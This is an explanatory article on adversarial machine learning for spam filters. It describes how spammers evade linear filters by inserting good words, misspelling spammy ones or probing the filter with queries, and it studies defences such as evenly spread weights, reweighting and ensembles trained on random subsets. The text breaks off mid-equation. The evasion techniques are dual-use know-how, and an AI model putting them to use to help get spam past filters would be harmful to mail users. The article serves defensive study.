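# Classifier ensembles and evenly spread feature weights as defences against spam filter evasion

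## How spam filters weigh words and how spammers exploit the weights

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into legitimate mail and spam, the unsolicited messages that advertisers and fraudsters send in bulk. Since the early 2000s, many filters have used a statistical learning algorithm, which finds the words that go with each kind of mail in messages people have labelled and gives each word a numerical weight. This works well on ordinary mail, but spammers can reword their messages to evade the filter, and they need to change only a few words if its decision depends on only a few.

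Researchers in the 2000s worked on two remedies for this weakness, both of which respond to the way an ordinary filter adds up its evidence. One changes the training so that importance spreads over many words. The other replaces the single filter with an ensemble, a set of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) whose outputs combine into one verdict.

### From message to score

The designer of a spam filter chooses a fixed list of features, usually words. For each email, the filter first records a 1 for every feature the email contains and a 0 for every one it lacks, ignoring word order and repetition. The list may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of words, so nearly all the entries for any one email are 0.

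A linear filter gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. With $x_i$ for the 1 or 0 of feature $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, the score of a message is

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

and the filter flags the message as spam when the score reaches a threshold. Words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail have negative ones. Suppose "prescription" weighs 2.0, "pills" 1.5 and "meeting" −1.2, and the threshold is 3. A message with the first two words scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. Add "meeting" and it scores 2.3, which is low enough for the inbox.

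SpamAssassin, an open-source filter used in many of this field's experiments, works this way, although most of its features are broader than single words. They include typical spam phrases and malformed headers left by known bulk-mailing programs. *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) describes it as a linear classifier over several hundred yes-or-no features, nine of them tied to the output of a built-in text classifier. Apache SpamAssassin's guide *Adjusting Rule Scores* gives a default threshold of 5.0 and works through a spam message that got past a server with a threshold of 9.0. Three exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.65, an HTML-only body added 0.32, and three other HTML tests added 0.1 each. The text classifier, which found no evidence either way, added 0.001, bringing the total to 1.3. The software is still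 in use, and version 4.0.2 was released on 30 August 2025.

### How training sets the weights

Naive Bayes, the most popular early method, sets each word's weight separately. It divides the word's frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail, and the weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the result. A word ten times as common in spam has a weight of about 2.3, and one a hundred times as common has a weight of about 4.6.

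Other methods set all the weights together by correcting mistakes. SpamAssassin moved to one of these, a perceptron, with version 3.0.0. As Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, explains, the program takes one training message at a time, computes its score and squeezes that score into a number $y$ between 0 and 1. It then shifts the weight of every test that the message triggered in proportion to

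$$y(1-y)(\text{answer} - y),$$

where the answer is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Fifteen passes through the training messages take about 15 seconds, against several hours for the genetic algorithm that did the job before.

Both training methods tend to concentrate weight on a few strongly indicative words. In naive Bayes, a word that is much more common in one class than the other has an extreme ratio, and so a large weight. In the perceptron, the weight of a word that occurs almost only in spam moves in the same direction nearly every time training adjusts it, while an ambiguous word's weight moves up after some messages and down after others. The correction also shrinks towards zero once the strong words alone bring $y$ close to the right answer, so weaker words in the same message gain little weight.

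Relying heavily on a few informative words does not hurt a filter on an ordinary test, because designers usually test it on mail from the same source as the training mail, where those words are about as common and as informative as before. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, warned against trusting any single feature too much, "however informative it may seem at training time". Their example was "hurricane", a word that can reliably indicate spam in one season's mail and be missing from the next. A spammer can also remove such words deliberately, and will start with those that carry the most weight. SpamAssassin's developers evidently saw this risk. According to Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, they adjusted the learned weights by hand because they did not consider those weights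 reliable enough.

### Adding good words, disguising bad ones

A spammer can lower a message's score in two ways. Good word insertion adds words typical of legitimate mail, which switches features with negative weights from 0 to 1. Bad word obfuscation removes or misspells words typical of spam, which switches features with positive weights from 1 to 0. A reader still understands "vi@gra", but the filter's entry for "viagra" is now 0. In a linear filter, each switch lowers the score by the size of that feature's weight, whatever else the message contains. Insertion can be taken further than obfuscation, because a message has only so many spammy words to disguise but has room for any number of good words.

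Early experiments concentrated on adding words to spam. In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded a very short spam message advertising a spyware remover with between 10 and 400 random words, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. They tested the variants on two real filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both trained on public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. SpamBayes also weighs good features against bad ones, though its formula is more elaborate than a plain sum, and it sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. With 50 words from a list of common English words, it classed only 16 of the 1,000 variants as spam and the rest as unsure. With 100 words, 943 passed as legitimate, and with 200 all of them did. Words drawn from a whole dictionary were far less effective, with no variants passing at 100 words and 858 passing at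 400. CRM114 caught every variant in every test.

All of these variants came from a single message with almost no headers, so the counts are weak evidence about spam in general. They also depended heavily on the mail used for training. Meyer (2004) reported a rerun of the test in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. When trained on public mail collections, SpamBayes did worse than in the original test, passing 319 of 1,000 variants as legitimate with only 50 added words. When trained on Meyer's own mail, it passed none at any length, though it often answered "unsure". Words that a filter learns to associate with legitimate mail from one person's messages may not have the same weight when it is trained on another's.

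In a much larger experiment in 2005, described in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, with nearly 290,000 features. They used naive Bayes and a maximum entropy filter, which for yes-or-no features is the same as logistic regression, a method that fits all the weights together. They set both filters to flag 10 percent of legitimate mail by mistake, a high figure that partly reflects users' labelling errors. In a brief trial at 5 percent, the filters were easier to attack.

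At that setting, logistic regression missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but its weights were more extreme. To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 point above the threshold. The most negative weight was then −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression. One well-chosen word could therefore move a typical blocked message almost two thirds of the way to the threshold in logistic regression, even though that filter would have ranked first in any ordinary test.

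How much padding spam with extra words helped a spammer depended on the words chosen. Random dictionary words backfired against both filters because so many spammers had already used them that they had become signs of spam. The most frequent English words worked, but usually only when the spammer added more than 1,000 of them. Choosing words that were most common in ordinary English text relative to a public archive of spam worked better, and sending test messages to the filter worked better still. In this method, the attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second word by word until the filter only just classifies it as spam. If adding a candidate word then gets the message through, the word is good. With more queries, the attacker can also rank the good words by checking which of them cancel out a given spammy word.

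| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Logistic regression: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency ranking, best text collection | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek calculated these figures from average weights, but they also ran the query attacks on actual messages, adding up to 100 words chosen at random from a list of 1,000. With the list that took fewer queries to build, the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked fell by 63 percent, and with the better list it fell by 87 percent. For logistic regression, both figures were above 99 percent. Naive Bayes was slightly easier to beat for an attacker who could only guess, but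 one who could probe the filter could find the large weights of logistic regression, and needed about a third as many words to beat it as to beat naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek first retrained logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights, and the attacks then needed 60 to 100 percent more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that an even stronger penalty would reduce accuracy on normal mail. Frequent retraining worked much better. After they added attacked messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, that result applies to word lists the filter has already been trained on, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that retraining would outpace the search for new ones.

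Spammers can evade filters without a word list by inserting pieces of legitimate email into spam. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a test of this attack by Webb and colleagues on about a million messages. Four filters that were up to 98 percent accurate on normal mail dropped to between 50 and 75 percent under the attack.

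### What an attacker may know

Most of the spread in these results comes from differences in the attacker's knowledge. If the attacker knows every feature, every weight and the threshold, the best attack, called the worst-case attack, is to sort the features by the size of their weights and work down the list, deleting each spammy word that is present and inserting each good word that is absent, until the permitted number of changes runs out.

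Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, tested eight linear filters against an attack that changes words in spam. The filters were built with two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight performed almost identically on unaltered mail, but they failed at very different rates under attack. Logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary performed best at every number of changes. Even so, changing somewhere between 30 and 50 words per message was enough to get all the test spam past any of the eight.

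Few spammers will see a filter's weights. A more realistic attacker trains a stand-in filter, or surrogate, on similar mail and attacks the real filter using the words the surrogate weighs most heavily. The frequency ranking in Lowd and Meek's experiment was a crude surrogate, since naive Bayes computes its weights in nearly the same way, by comparing word frequencies. The weakest attacker knows nothing and picks words blindly. In their 2010 experiments, Biggio and colleagues simulated these weaker attackers by swapping randomly chosen pairs in the true ranking of features, or by shuffling it completely.

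Lowd and Meek proved in a second 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*, that an attacker who can only submit messages and see the verdicts can get a given spam message past any linear filter of this kind with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. The number of queries grows only polynomially, so it stays manageable. To stay within this limit on word changes, the attacker starts from a message that passes, then undoes every unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever possible, until neither step is possible. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the filter less than it seems to, and a defence that depends on that secrecy is weak.

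All these attacks alter the messages that reach the filter but leave the filter unchanged, and they are usually called evasion. In poisoning, spammers instead tamper with the mail the filter learns from. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words planted in spam biased a filter towards calling mail spam. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in the other. Evenly spread weights and ensembles are defences against evasion, and they assume that the training data are sound.

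### The case for several classifiers

A single filter may rely on a few words that spammers can exploit, but several filters might not share the same weak words. The members of an ensemble can differ because each trains on its own random sample of messages, as in bagging, or of words, as in the random subspace method. Early proponents of ensembles in security argued that an attacker would have to evade more than one classifier. Biggio and colleagues found in 2010 that nobody had supported this claim with clear theory or evidence, and they cited a counterexample from biometrics, where an impostor could defeat a system that checked several bodily traits by faking just one. An attacker only has to change the ensemble's combined verdict, which may not require fooling every member, depending on how their outputs are combined.

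## Why concentrated weights make evasion cheap

Anyone who knows a linear filter's weights can calculate the smallest number of words a spammer must change to get a given message through. When a few words carry most of the weight, the spammer usually needs to change only a few words. The exceptions depend on the messages the filter receives, so they can't be identified from the weights alone. The same calculation works for an ensemble that averages the scores of linear filters, because the ensemble is itself a linear filter in which each word's weight is the average of its weights in the members.

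### The fewest changes that get a message through

The arithmetic is simpler with the threshold moved into the score. The filter subtracts the threshold from the sum of the weights and flags the message if the result is 0 or more:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n \ge 0.$$

Here $w_0$, called the bias, is the threshold with its sign reversed, so a bias of −2 means a threshold of 2.

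Let the gain $d_i$ be the amount by which flipping feature $i$ between 0 and 1 lowers the score:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if the word is in the message} \\ -w_i & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

Spammy words that are in the message have positive gains, and so do good words that are missing from it. A negative gain means that the flip would raise the score, as deleting a good word would. Because the score is a plain sum, flipping several features lowers it by the sum of their gains. The worst-case attack follows directly:

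1. Work out the gain of every feature for this message.
2. Discard the features whose gain is zero or negative.
3. Sort the rest, largest gain first.
4. Flip them in that order, and stop as soon as the score is below 0.

With the gains sorted so that $d_{(1)} \ge d_{(2)} \ge \dots$, the number of changes is the smallest $k$ for which

$$d_{(1)} + d_{(2)} + \dots + d_{(k)} > g(\mathbf{x}).$$

If the list runs out before the score drops below 0, no rewording will get the message past the filter.

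Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy, because it takes the largest gain available at each step without looking ahead. This one always finds the best answer, although greedy procedures often don't. Suppose some other choice of $k$ words gets the message through. If a word outside the $k$ largest gains is swapped for an unused word among them, the score stays the same or falls further, so the message still gets through. Repeating the swap eventually turns any successful choice into the top $k$, so if the top $k$ fail, every other set of $k$ words fails too. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove this formally in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They also show that the same question is NP-complete for neural networks with hidden layers, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

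For example, a filter with a bias of −2 that flags any score of 0 or higher might give the six spam words in a message weights of 3, 1.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights add up to 6, so the message scores 4. Deleting the first word lowers the score to 1, and then deleting the second lowers it to −0.5, so the spammer needs only two deletions. If a second filter has the same bias and threshold but gives each word a weight of 1, the message still scores 4, but each deletion removes only 1 point. Four deletions lower the score to 0, which the filter still flags, so the spammer needs five. Testing the two filters on the unaltered message would not reveal this difference, because both give it the same score.

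Good words go into the same sorted list. If both filters also give "meeting" a weight of −1.2 and the message lacks that word, inserting it has a gain of 1.2. The attacker still needs two changes to evade the uneven filter, the deletions worth 3 and 1.5. Evading the even filter now takes four, because the insertion and three deletions together remove 4.2 points. A single large negative weight can undo some of the benefit of evenly weighted spam words. Large negative weights are also why Lowd and Meek's probing attacker beat logistic regression so easily.

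No single change can lower the score by more than the largest absolute weight, so the number of changes must exceed the message's score divided by that weight. Without "meeting", the number must exceed 4/3 for the uneven filter and 4 for the even one, so the attacker needs at least two changes to evade the uneven filter and at least five to evade the even one. In this example, these minimums happen to equal the exact number of changes needed. Some training methods limit the largest weight to raise this minimum.

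A filter's weights are the same for every message, so a spammer can sort them once and use the list for a whole campaign, skipping any changes that a particular message does not allow. If the filter records only whether a word appears, the spammer can use each word for only one change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, attacked linear filters for malicious PDF files that counted how often each keyword appeared. The attacker could therefore add the keyword with the most useful weight repeatedly, up to a fixed maximum, before moving on to the next. Between 5 and 10 changes were almost always enough to evade the filter.

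The proof that the greedy attack is optimal assumes that each change alters only one feature and that all changes hurt the spammer equally. If misspelling one word loses more customers than misspelling another, finding the attack that loses the fewest becomes a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by both value and weight, and taking the largest gains first can miss the best choice. The number of changes also doesn't show whether a person could still read the message. Biggio and colleagues note that experimenters can simulate the attack by editing the 1s and 0s that represent a message, without rewriting the email.

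The filter's hardness of evasion is the average of this per-message count over all the spam in a collection. The average can hide large differences between messages. A hardness of 10 could mean that every message needs about ten changes, or that half get through after two and the other half after 18.

### Scoring how evenly a filter spreads its weight

Computing hardness of evasion means attacking every spam message in a collection. A quicker approach looks only at the weights. Kołcz and Teo proposed in 2009 to sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest and record the share of the total held by the top $k$:

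$$F(k) = \frac{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(k)}|}{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(n)}|}.$$

If one feature has all the weight, $F(k)$ is 1 from the start. If all $n$ features have equal weight, $F(k)$ rises as slowly as it can, and equals $k/n$. Biggio and colleagues later condensed the curve into a single score, the weight evenness:

$$E = \frac{2\,\bigl(n - F(1) - F(2) - \dots - F(n)\bigr)}{n-1}.$$

A filter scores 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are equal in size. The table gives this score for the two filters from the example, leaving out "meeting".

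| | Weights 3, 1.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | Six weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F(1) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| F(2) | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| F(3) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| F(4) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| F(5) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| F(6) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum of F(k) | 4.98 | 3.50 |
| E | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Deletions needed | 2 | 5 |

For the uneven filter, $E = \tfrac{2}{5} \times (6 - 4.98) \approx 0.41$. $E$ equals 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, with the rescaling chosen so that the coefficient's maximum is 1.

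*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler measure, the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It is 0.33 for the uneven filter and 1 for the even one. This measure relates more directly to the floor on the attacker's effort, which also depends on the largest weight. Two filters with the same $E$ can have quite different largest weights.

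### What the evenness score leaves out

In the example, the more even filter is harder to evade, but that result depends on factors $E$ doesn't measure, such as the message's starting score. If all six words have a weight of 0.35 and the bias stays at −2, the weights are perfectly even and $E$ is still 1, but the message scores only 0.1 and a single deletion gets it through. The uneven filter, with an $E$ of 0.41, takes two deletions to evade. Multiplying all the weights by the same number or moving the threshold can bring spam much closer to passing the filter, but neither changes $E$.

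$E$ also does not account for which words a message contains. To isolate this effect, the next table compares two filters that give the message the same starting score of 4. Both use a dictionary of twelve spam words, six of which are in the message, and both have a bias of −2 and a total weight of 12.

| | Weights of the six words in the message | Weights of the six words not in it | E | Deletions needed |
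|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 3, 1.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 each | 0.64 | 2 |
| Filter B | 1 each | 6 for one word, 0 for the other five | 0.32 | 5 |

Filter A is twice as even by this measure but much easier for this spammer to evade. Filter B has one very heavy word, which lowers its $E$, but the spammer cannot exploit it because the message doesn't contain that word, and inserting it would raise the score. A message that contained the heavy word and none of the other eleven would also score 4 under filter B, and deleting that one word would get it through. Which filter is harder to evade overall therefore depends on how often spam contains the heavy word, and no formula based on the weights alone can account for that.

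A third omission is which changes an attacker can make. Deleting a keyword from a malicious PDF file can break the file, whereas adding one is easy, so Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers who only added keywords. One of their filters resisted this attack better than a standard one, even though its weights were less even. They attributed this to the evenness measure, which allows for both adding and removing keywords, and recommended separate measures for different kinds of attack.

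Spammers can make both kinds of change, but $E$ also doesn't depend on whether a weight is positive or negative. A filter can therefore have a fairly high $E$ and still be evaded by inserting one good word. If six spam words weigh 1 each and "meeting" weighs −4.5, $E$ is 0.67, but inserting "meeting" alone lowers the example message's score from 4 to −0.5.

Calculating evenness separately for each message, over the features it contains, removes part of the problem. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, studied malicious phone apps, which they also described by long lists of yes-or-no features. In a linear classifier, the weights alone give every app the same evenness, so they cannot show why one app is harder to disguise than another. Melis and colleagues multiplied each weight by the app's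 1 or 0 for that feature, so that only the features present counted. They then compared the resulting evenness with how well the classifier withstood an attack using that app. Across their four linear classifiers, the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.77 on one collection of apps and between 0.18 and 0.61 on a newer one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Evenness measured this way is therefore informative, though it was a rough guide at best for the newer apps.

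### Fewer words, cheaper evasion

A filter's dictionary, the list of words it checks for, also affects how widely the filter can spread its weight. Designers often shorten the list to save memory and training time, keeping the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection Against Evasion Attacks*, cut a dictionary of more than 20,000 words to 500 without significant loss of accuracy.

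Using fewer words can make a filter much less secure, however. Suppose the filter in the earlier example may use only two of the six spam words and still has to give the message a score of 4. Each word must weigh 3 on average. If the two weights are equal, a spammer can evade the filter by deleting both words, whereas the filter with six equal weights required five deletions. The words kept are also the most indicative of spam, so a spammer is likely to guess them first.

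Whether a larger dictionary makes the filter safer depends on how the learning method divides the weight among words. When a message contains an added spam word, training can move some weight to it from the strongest words, but each added good word gives the spammer another word to insert. In the 2014 test by Biggio and colleagues, the largest dictionary combined with logistic regression gave the best protection.

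Changing ten words in a message takes a spammer the same amount of work whether the filter's dictionary has 1,000 words or 20,000, so the number of changes is a better measure of how hard a filter is to evade than their share of the dictionary. Using the share would be a reasonable way to compare learning methods, since one might expect a filter with more words to withstand more changes.

A learning method can also shrink the dictionary automatically, by setting most of the weights to exactly zero. Engineers often want such sparse weights, particularly on phones and other small devices, because they save memory and processing time and make decisions easier to interpret. Demontis and colleagues point out that sparsity conflicts with spreading weight evenly, and they proposed a training penalty with an adjustable balance between the two.

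### Choosing a dictionary with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues tried to find small dictionaries that were hard to evade as well as accurate. Their filter was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which sets all the weights together so as to leave the widest possible gap between spam and legitimate mail in the training data. To build a dictionary, they used forward selection. The program starts with no words and adds one at a time, each time trying every remaining candidate and keeping the best. Ordinary forward selection judges candidates by accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues added a security term and chose the word that maximised

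$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the set of selected words, $G$ is accuracy on unaltered mail, $S$ is hardness of evasion, and $\lambda$ determines how much security counts. At every step they divided $S$ by the highest value among the candidates, so that its influence would not change as the dictionary grew. They tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for $\lambda$ and settled on 0.5, after deciding that they could tolerate a drop of up to 1 percent in the detection of unaltered spam.

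This takes a great deal of computing, because building up from one word to 499 out of 500 means trying about 125,000 candidate dictionaries, and the program has to train and attack filters for each one. *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the running time as very high for large-scale data and instead uses a selection method that does not depend on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues considered the running time acceptable because designers usually choose a dictionary before the filter goes into service.

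The test used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. The 500 candidate words came from the first 5,000 emails. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages at random from the rest, trained on half of them and tested on the other half, and repeated this five times. They built dictionaries of every size from 1 to 499 words with both kinds of selection. For dictionaries of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, they also measured how much spam the filter caught as the attacker changed up to 20 words per message, with the threshold set so that the filter flagged 1 percent of legitimate mail as spam.

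On unaltered mail, the security term made no significant difference, though the ordinary dictionaries were sometimes slightly ahead. At all four dictionary sizes tested, hardness of evasion was higher with the security term, and the filters built with it caught significantly more spam under attack. The attacker in the main test knew all the weights and used a greedy attack, which is optimal against a linear filter, so no other attack limited to the same number of word changes could have done better.

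Zhang and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew which words were in the dictionary but not their weights. This attacker trained a surrogate on only 500 emails, then used the full allowance of changes to push the surrogate's score as low as possible, because the real filter might still have flagged a message that only just passed the surrogate. Filters using the dictionaries built with the security term were again harder to evade. But with 20 changed words, even this attacker could get past the real filter almost every time. The selection method therefore raised the number of words a spammer had to change, but keeping the weights secret did not prevent evasion. The result does not show how an attacker would fare without knowing the dictionary.

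In a second test, on malicious PDF files, the security term favoured features that attackers would find hard to exploit. Attackers could add keywords but not remove them, and the program mostly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. This left attackers no easy way to make a malicious file resemble a legitimate one. Weight evenness would not have led to this choice, because it does not account for which changes attackers can make.

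Using $E$ as the security term would have removed the need to simulate attacks, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it could replace hardness of evasion. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 messages each, computed both measures for each classifier and found a correlation of almost zero. This surprised them, because earlier work had assumed that more even weights made a filter more secure. They suggested that $E$ falls short because it depends only on the weights and ignores the data, which is also why filter A could have more even weights than filter B and still be easier to evade.

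The finding rules out $E$ as a replacement for simulated attacks, at least for ranking filters like these. It is weaker evidence against spreading weight as a defence. Classifiers trained in the same way on similar small samples probably differ little in evenness, so differences in their starting scores and in the words they rely on could easily hide the effect of evenness. A training method that deliberately evens out the weights might change $E$ much more than chance differences between samples do.

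*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) compared several spam filters with a 1,000-word dictionary. They performed almost equally well on unaltered mail, but only two withstood word changes better than a standard SVM. Those two had more uniform weights, and the paper attributes their advantage to the greater number of words an attacker had to change. But they also differed from the standard SVM in how they anticipated attacks during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of even weights.

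## Reweighting features and averaging filters trained on random subsets

One way to even out a filter's weights is to alter its training data. If the strongest words are removed or weakened during part of the training, the filter has to rely more on weaker words, and their weights grow. Spam researchers adopted this idea in 2009 from work on labelling names and phrases in news text.

### Strong features that crowd out weak ones

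Language-processing programs of the 2000s often had hundreds of thousands of overlapping features. In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) argued that adding a strong feature to such a program could leave weaker but informative features with too little weight, an effect they called weight undertraining. This happens because the strong feature leaves little error for the weaker ones to correct, as in SpamAssassin's perceptron. Undertraining differs from overfitting, in which a program learns chance patterns from its training data.

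Their illustration comes from an early self-driving vehicle that Dean Pomerleau described in 1995. A neural network learned to steer along a dirt road and did well in one direction, but it swerved from side to side on the way back. It had relied mostly on a ditch, which was on the right throughout training and on the left once the vehicle turned around. The network also had features for the edges of the road, but these were faint on dirt, and training had given them little influence.

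Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with logistic regression on artificial data. Ten weak variables, drawn independently from a normal distribution, together set the probability that the correct answer was 1:

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10})}}.$$

The experiment added an eleventh variable to ten weak ones, equal to $\alpha(x_1+\dots+x_{10})$ plus a little noise. At $\alpha = 0$ it was pure noise, and at high values of $\alpha$ it was enough to determine the probability by itself. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 examples and then removed the eleventh variable from the test data, repeating this on 100 random data sets for each value of $\alpha$. The removal made no difference when $\alpha$ was small, but accuracy dropped steeply when it was large, even though the ten weak variables still contained all the information the classifier needed. A spammer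 exploits the same weakness by misspelling the word a filter relies on most.

Sutton and colleagues' remedy was feature bagging. The designer divides the features into groups, which may overlap, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models. In the driving example, one model would get the ditch and another the edges of the road, so that the ditch could not suppress the edges during training. In their tests, they chose two groups by hand. When the task was to find names in Reuters news stories, one model used fragments of words, such as prefixes and suffixes, and the other used lists of known people, places and companies. Both also used basic features such as the word itself.

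The combined model raised the F1 score, which balances missed names against false ones, from the single model's 85.45 percent to 86.61 percent, even though the single model was trained on all the features. On a second task, finding noun phrases in the *Wall Street Journal*, the score rose from 94.34 to 94.77 percent. The word lists improved the results on that task only with feature bagging, which is good evidence that ordinary training was wasting some of the features. But no attacker was involved, and the test sentences came from the same newspapers as the training sentences, so the gains are little evidence of how the method would perform against deliberate evasion.

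### Rescaling the features and training again

Kołcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, applied the idea to email. They reasoned that if a spammer knows which words best distinguish spam from legitimate mail, a filter should rely on those words less than its training data would justify. A spammer could make reasonable guesses at many of them. Relying on them less might make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail, where they are still the best evidence.

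Feature reweighting trains two filters in sequence, using the first filter's output to rescale the features and then training the second on the rescaled data. This can change how weight is distributed among the features. For example, if the program records the presence of a strong word as $c = 0.5$ instead of 1, and the second filter gives it a weight of $v$, the word adds $cv$ to a message's score. Its effective weight is therefore $w = cv$. After training, the program can store $w$ and record the word's presence or absence as 1 or 0 again. The finished filter is an ordinary linear filter, so it takes no longer to run.

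The rescaling matters because many training methods include a penalty on large weights, usually proportional to their squares. In terms of the effective weight, the penalty for this word is

$$\lambda v^2 = \lambda\,\frac{w^2}{c^2},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Halving $c$ makes the same effective weight four times as expensive, so training shifts some of the work to other words in the same messages. A perceptron has no penalty, but rescaling slows the word down in a different way. Each correction to $v$ is proportional to $c$, and the word's contribution to the score includes another factor of $c$, so its effective weight grows at a quarter of the usual speed. Weaker words meanwhile take a larger share of the corrections.

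Some training methods cancel out the rescaling. Naive Bayes only counts how often each word occurs, so recording a different number for its presence changes nothing. Logistic regression without a penalty, if it has a single best solution and is trained until it reaches it, doubles $v$ to make up for the halved $c$. The amount of rescaling is also a matter of judgement, since scaling down the strong words too much discards the filter's best evidence.

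### Training on random subsets of words or messages

Kołcz and Teo's other method, which they called averaging, is feature bagging with random groups. It needs no judgement about which features compete with each other. Biggio and colleagues recognised it as nearly the same as the random subspace method, which Ho had developed in the 1990s for decision trees, classifiers that work through a branching series of questions. Applied to a linear spam filter with a list of $n$ words, the method has four steps:

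1. Choose the number of ensemble members, $M$, and the number of words each one may use, $F$.
2. For each member, draw $F$ words at random from the list.
3. Set every other word to 0 in all the training messages, and train a linear filter on the result.
4. To classify a new message, average the scores of the $M$ filters.

Bagging keeps all the words and varies the messages instead:

1. Choose the number of members, $M$.
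2. For each member, draw $N$ messages at random from the $N$ training messages, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. Train a linear filter on that sample, repeats included.
4. Average the scores, as before.

Because each message goes back into the pool after it is drawn, some appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The chance that a sample omits a given message is $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37 percent for any large $N$. A designer can also draw fewer than $N$ messages, which leaves out more.

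Kołcz and Teo expected random subspaces to help because strong and weak words would often land in different subsets, so the weights of weaker features "will not be overwhelmed by the highly indicative ones". Suppose "prescription" and "refill" often occur in the same spam, and each filter in the ensemble has a 50% chance of receiving each word. The table shows made-up but plausible weights for the four cases.

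| Words available to the member | Weight of "prescription" | Weight of "refill" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Only "prescription" | 3.2 | 0 |
| Only "refill" | 0 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the four cases | 1.55 | 0.63 |

"Prescription" has six times the weight of "refill" in a filter trained on both words, but about two and a half times the weight in the average of filters trained on random subsets.

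Most of the drop in the weight of "prescription" occurs because every word is missing from about half the members. This roughly halves all the weights, and the bias too if it follows the same pattern, but does not improve security. The useful change is in the third row, where "refill" gains weight because training has no better word to use. If both words kept their original weights whenever they were available, the averages would be 1.5 and 0.25, and "prescription" would still weigh six times as much as "refill". The method therefore needs a learning algorithm that sets the weights together. Naive Bayes gives "refill" the same weight whether or not "prescription" is available, so averaging its filters over random subspaces would not make the weights more even, except by chance.

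Luck can also make them less even. The chance that none of the members receives a given word is

$$\left(1-\frac{F}{n}\right)^M.$$

If each member gets 30 percent of the words, an ensemble of five leaves about 17 percent of the list with a weight of zero. With 10 members this falls to 3 percent, and with 20 to below 0.1 percent. Even among the remaining words in the ensemble of five, one word might appear in four members and an equally useful word in only one.

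Bagging acts less directly, because the most informative words are usually common enough to appear in every sample. It mainly affects words that seem informative because of a few messages. A word that occurs in three training messages is missing from about 5 percent of full-size samples, but from about 41 percent of samples 30 percent as large. Biggio and colleagues suggested that these omissions might lower the average weight of the most informative words and raise that of the others. Statisticians had studied bagging's effect on accuracy for years, but Biggio and colleagues found its effect on the weights too difficult to derive mathematically, so they tested it on email.

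### Why the average is still a single target

Averaging linear filters always produces another linear filter. If member $j$ has a bias of $w_0^{(j)}$ and weights $w_i^{(j)}$, the ensemble's score is

$$
\begin{aligned}
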